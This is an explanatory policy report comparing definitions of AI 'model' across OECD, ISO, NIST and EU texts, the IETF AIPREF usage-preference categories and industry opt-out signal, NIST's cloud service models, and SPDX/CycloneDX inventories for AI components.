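| OECD, 2019 | "an actionable representation of all or part of the external environment" |
| OECD, 2022 | A representation that also "interacts with" real or virtual environments |
| OECD, 2024 | A core component "used to make inferences from inputs to produce outputs", among other meanings |

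In 2019 the OECD used a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns a system's inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged that concept into "model" to simplify its framework. Sun and colleagues object that a model cannot interact with anything. When a model is used to play a video game, it only gives each possible move a probability, and the software around it makes the move.

The OECD had a good reason to change the definition again in 2024. Some systems learn by trial and error which action pays off, without representing the world, so they had no model under the 2019 wording. Language models also fit the word "representation" poorly. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 was at first a model of the text it was trained on, and that fine-tuning turned it into, at best, an imprecise model of the perfect assistant. The word "model" needed a new meaning, but the OECD added one without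 removing the old ones. Sun and colleagues count five descriptions of a model in the 2024 document.

Other organisations adopted parts of this wording. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard for AI terminology, took its definition of "model" from older standards but refers to the OECD's 2019 report on the life cycle of AI systems. NIST adapted the definition of "AI system" in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the OECD and ISO. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act built on the 2019 OECD text, and the final Act moved closer to the OECD's revised version.

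The OECD in turn revised its definition partly to match the law that the EU was writing, and its 2024 document quotes ISO's definition of a model. Shared wording makes it easier for companies to work in several countries, but the agreement is weak evidence that the wording is good, because the organisations did not arrive at it independently.

Suppose a law required developers to report every time their model "interacts with" someone else's computer. A model never does this under the 2019 meaning, but under the 2022 meaning it might do so whenever an agent program clicks a button on a website. The developer of an open-weight model would then have to report events it cannot see.

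According to the OECD's 2024 document, its definition of an AI system "intentionally does not address" liability, which the OECD leaves to each country's law. The OECD also acknowledges that people interpret the word "model" differently. Governments with very different liability laws probably could not have agreed on anything much narrower. Sun and colleagues accept that a non-binding text can leave these points open. They think the trouble starts when a legislator copies the wording into a law that has to assign duties.

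That risk is plausible, but the review identifies no case that a court or regulator decided wrongly because of the OECD's wording. Sun and colleagues themselves attribute the different outcomes for Clearview AI mainly to differences between privacy laws.

### Splitting "no AI" into uses

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, to stay away from some or all of a site. The file covers access but has no standard way to express what a company may do with a page after collecting it. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) to develop such a standard.

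The owner of a recipe website that earns money from advertising might want search engines to list her lasagne recipe, because they send her visitors. She might not want a chatbot to print the recipe, because then nobody would visit her site. A signal that just meant "no AI" would not express these preferences, since search engines also use AI to rank pages. It could also apply to software that reads the recipe aloud to a blind cook.

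The group's first drafts already separated several uses. But according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), participants raised a more basic objection when the chairs asked for final comments in September 2025. They argued that AI is "a technique, not a purpose", so a preference about AI is like a preference about whether programmers may use Python. The group moved towards categories based on what a company does with a page.

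At the IETF's AIPREF meeting in April 2026, participants provisionally agreed to delete the definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because no category needed them (IETF, *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has three categories.

| Category | Meaning, slightly shortened | The lasagne recipe |
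|---|---|---|
| AI Training | Using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative model | A developer trains a chatbot's model on it |
| AI Use | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly | A chatbot fetches it to answer a question about dinner |
| Search | Using content in an application that mainly selects pages and directs people to them | A search engine lists it with a link and a short excerpt |

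A website owner could publish "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y". These categories do not name parts of the technology, and the editors deliberately avoid describing how systems work internally. The training category still applies to whoever trains the model, but the use category could apply to an inference provider that adds web pages to prompts, or to the maker of an agent program that does the same from the user's computer.

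**AI Use** has caused the most argument. Open Future, which employs the draft's co-editor Paul Keller, describes both sides in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025). Supporters pointed out that publishers want to control this use and that some other standards already include it. Opponents feared that if a later law made the preferences binding, websites would gain control over almost anything a reader does with a page, including converting it into an accessible format. Open Future thought this fear overstated the effect of the EU's code of practice for model developers, which commits them to respect such signals only for training.

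The chairs had the category removed in August 2025 because they saw no path to agreement. In April 2026 two participants argued that the group needed it because automated retrieval for chatbots was replacing search traffic and hurting small publishers. They also mentioned "Frankenstein recipes", in which a chatbot combines parts of different recipes into a dish that nobody has cooked. Another participant replied that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

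The August 2026 draft from Keller and Thomson still covered only training and search. The September draft brought back AI Use, with the exception for content that the user provides directly. Under this exception, the owner's preference does not apply if a cook copies the lasagne recipe into a chatbot, but it is unclear whether it applies if the cook pastes in the recipe's web address and the chatbot fetches the page. It is also unclear whether the preference applies when someone asks an agent program such as Comet to summarise the page already on the screen.

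Search was difficult because it also involves training. At a meeting in Zürich in autumn 2025, a search company's representatives explained that even traditional search has a strong need to train models on the pages it lists. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) reports that participants could not agree on the name either, because people mean very different things by "search", so they used the placeholder "Lederhosen".

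Under the current draft, permission for search overrides the other two preferences. A search engine may train a ranking model on the recipe even if the owner has refused training, as long as the model and its outputs are used only for search. This is probably the only way to give her what she wants. But she cannot inspect the search company's models, so she has to trust the company to keep its search models separate from the others.

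Participants in April disagreed about which models the definition of **training** should cover. Some wanted to leave out simple tools such as spam filters. Others worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model to sort pages and later uses it to write text. A poll of the room favoured a broad definition covering all AI models, but the September draft covers only generative ones. If a company trained a sorting model on the recipe and released it as a chatbot two years later, it is unclear whether the original training went against the owner's wishes.

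Keller and Thomson also include a section, still under discussion, that would require developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences of the websites whose data trained it. Those preferences would otherwise reach only the first developer. With the requirement, a company that downloaded open weights could learn them too.

The draft carries a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. The standard was originally due in August 2025, but in November 2026 the chairs were still polling members about another meeting in February 2027. Cooper (2026) judges in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has made progress on training and mostly settled on a provisional definition of search, but is still arguing about AI use. A finished standard would ensure that the company receiving a preference can understand it, but would not force anyone to follow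 it.

On 30 October 2026, without waiting for the IETF, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* describes it as an ordinary entry in robots.txt. A website's owner could use it to refuse AI training by every participating company at once, including through crawlers the owner doesn't know about. The proposal comes from an Anthropic employee and has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper thinks it may become the usual method anyway if enough websites adopt it. She also points out that it has no counterpart for search, although two of its supporters run almost the whole web search market.

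The signal's scope differs between companies. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training". Google will also apply the signal to grounding, which means giving Gemini web pages to base its answers on, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). The recipe site's owner could publish one line that keeps her lasagne recipe out of Gemini's grounded answers but not necessarily out of ChatGPT's. She may still need a separate entry for OpenAI, which is keeping its existing crawler controls.

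It is also not settled whom a signal addresses. On 6 November a participant asked on the IETF group's mailing list which party a reading of robots.txt binds, and for how long. The answer matters if one company collects the recipe and another trains on it a year later, after the owner has changed her mind.

### How NIST divided "the cloud"

The computing industry had a similar problem with "the cloud", which could mean webmail, rented servers or almost anything people reached through the internet. In 2011, after 15 drafts, NIST published Peter Mell and Timothy Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, which kept the broad term and listed five characteristics that a cloud service needs, such as letting customers add capacity without asking the provider's staff. It also divided cloud services into three "service models", which are ways of supplying a service and are unrelated to trained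 models.

| Service model | What the customer gets | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Software as a service | A finished application, such as webmail | At most a few settings |
| Platform as a service | A place to run its own programs | Those programs, and perhaps some settings around them |
| Infrastructure as a service | Basic computing power, storage and networks | The operating system, storage and programs |

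The division into infrastructure, platform and software as a service helps establish who has to install an operating system's security updates. Normally the customer does under infrastructure as a service, and the provider does under the other two. A contract or security policy can use the three names without explaining the technology each time.

NIST's definition of cloud computing does not cover how long a provider may keep data, which country it must store the data in or who pays after a leak. Mell and Grance meant it as a basis for comparing services, so these gaps are not a mistake. It also left some cases unclear, and in 2018 NIST published further guidance on how to decide whether something is a cloud service and which of the three service models it fits.

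The broad term also remains in the law. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, imposes duties on providers of "cloud computing services" as a group and mentions the service models only in its introductory paragraphs. This is sensible because webmail companies and companies that rent out servers both need to protect their systems.

NIST's three cloud service categories fit some AI services. Renting bare graphics processors is infrastructure as a service, and a chatbot website is software as a service. An API for a trained model is harder to classify, because the customer gets a finished product but builds other programs with it. The categories depend on what the customer controls, not on who made the software. They separate the data centre from the inference provider, but they don't cover a model developer that only publishes weights or an agent program on a laptop.

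### Inventories that software can read

A bill of materials lists the parts of one product, so it can be more exact than a general definition. The two main formats for software are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both first covered ordinary software components and later added trained models and datasets. Because programs can read the lists, a company with 500 products could quickly find every one that contains a model with a newly discovered backdoor.

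The table compares versions of the two formats from 2024.

| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type, training details, limitations, energy use | Architecture, intended uses, limitations, test results, energy use |
| Data | How someone collected it, its size, known bias, sensitive personal information | Contents, sensitivity, who is responsible for it |
| Service | No entry type of its own | Provider, network address, kinds of data and the direction in which they travel |

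The CycloneDX service entry could fill the gap in the House chairs' proposed "AI bill of materials". Airbnb could list Qwen as the model, Alibaba as its developer and an American inference provider as the service that receives guests' messages. The format can also record the provider's postal address, but the servers may be in another country.

Neither version has a standard field for how long a host keeps prompts, what numerical precision it runs the model at, or which commands an agent program runs without approval. A company can add custom fields, but other companies' software will not be able to interpret them. SPDX does have a field for whether an AI component can act without human involvement ("yes", "no" or "no assertion"). For an assistant like Claude Code, the correct value depends on the mode the user has chosen, so a single value for the whole product would not be very informative.

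Most fields are also optional, so a valid CycloneDX entry for a model needs little more than a name and can leave out the training data. The format lets a developer record which earlier model a new one came from. Anysphere could have listed Kimi K2.5 as the ancestor of Composer 2 in an inventory, but the format would not have required it.

A buyer can check some entries without trusting the supplier. Both formats can store a digital fingerprint of a file, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can confirm that they match the ones in the inventory. Customers of a hosted service can't do this because they never receive the file. If the host switches to a compressed copy after the supplier issues the inventory, the inventory will be out of date, and the customer may not notice.
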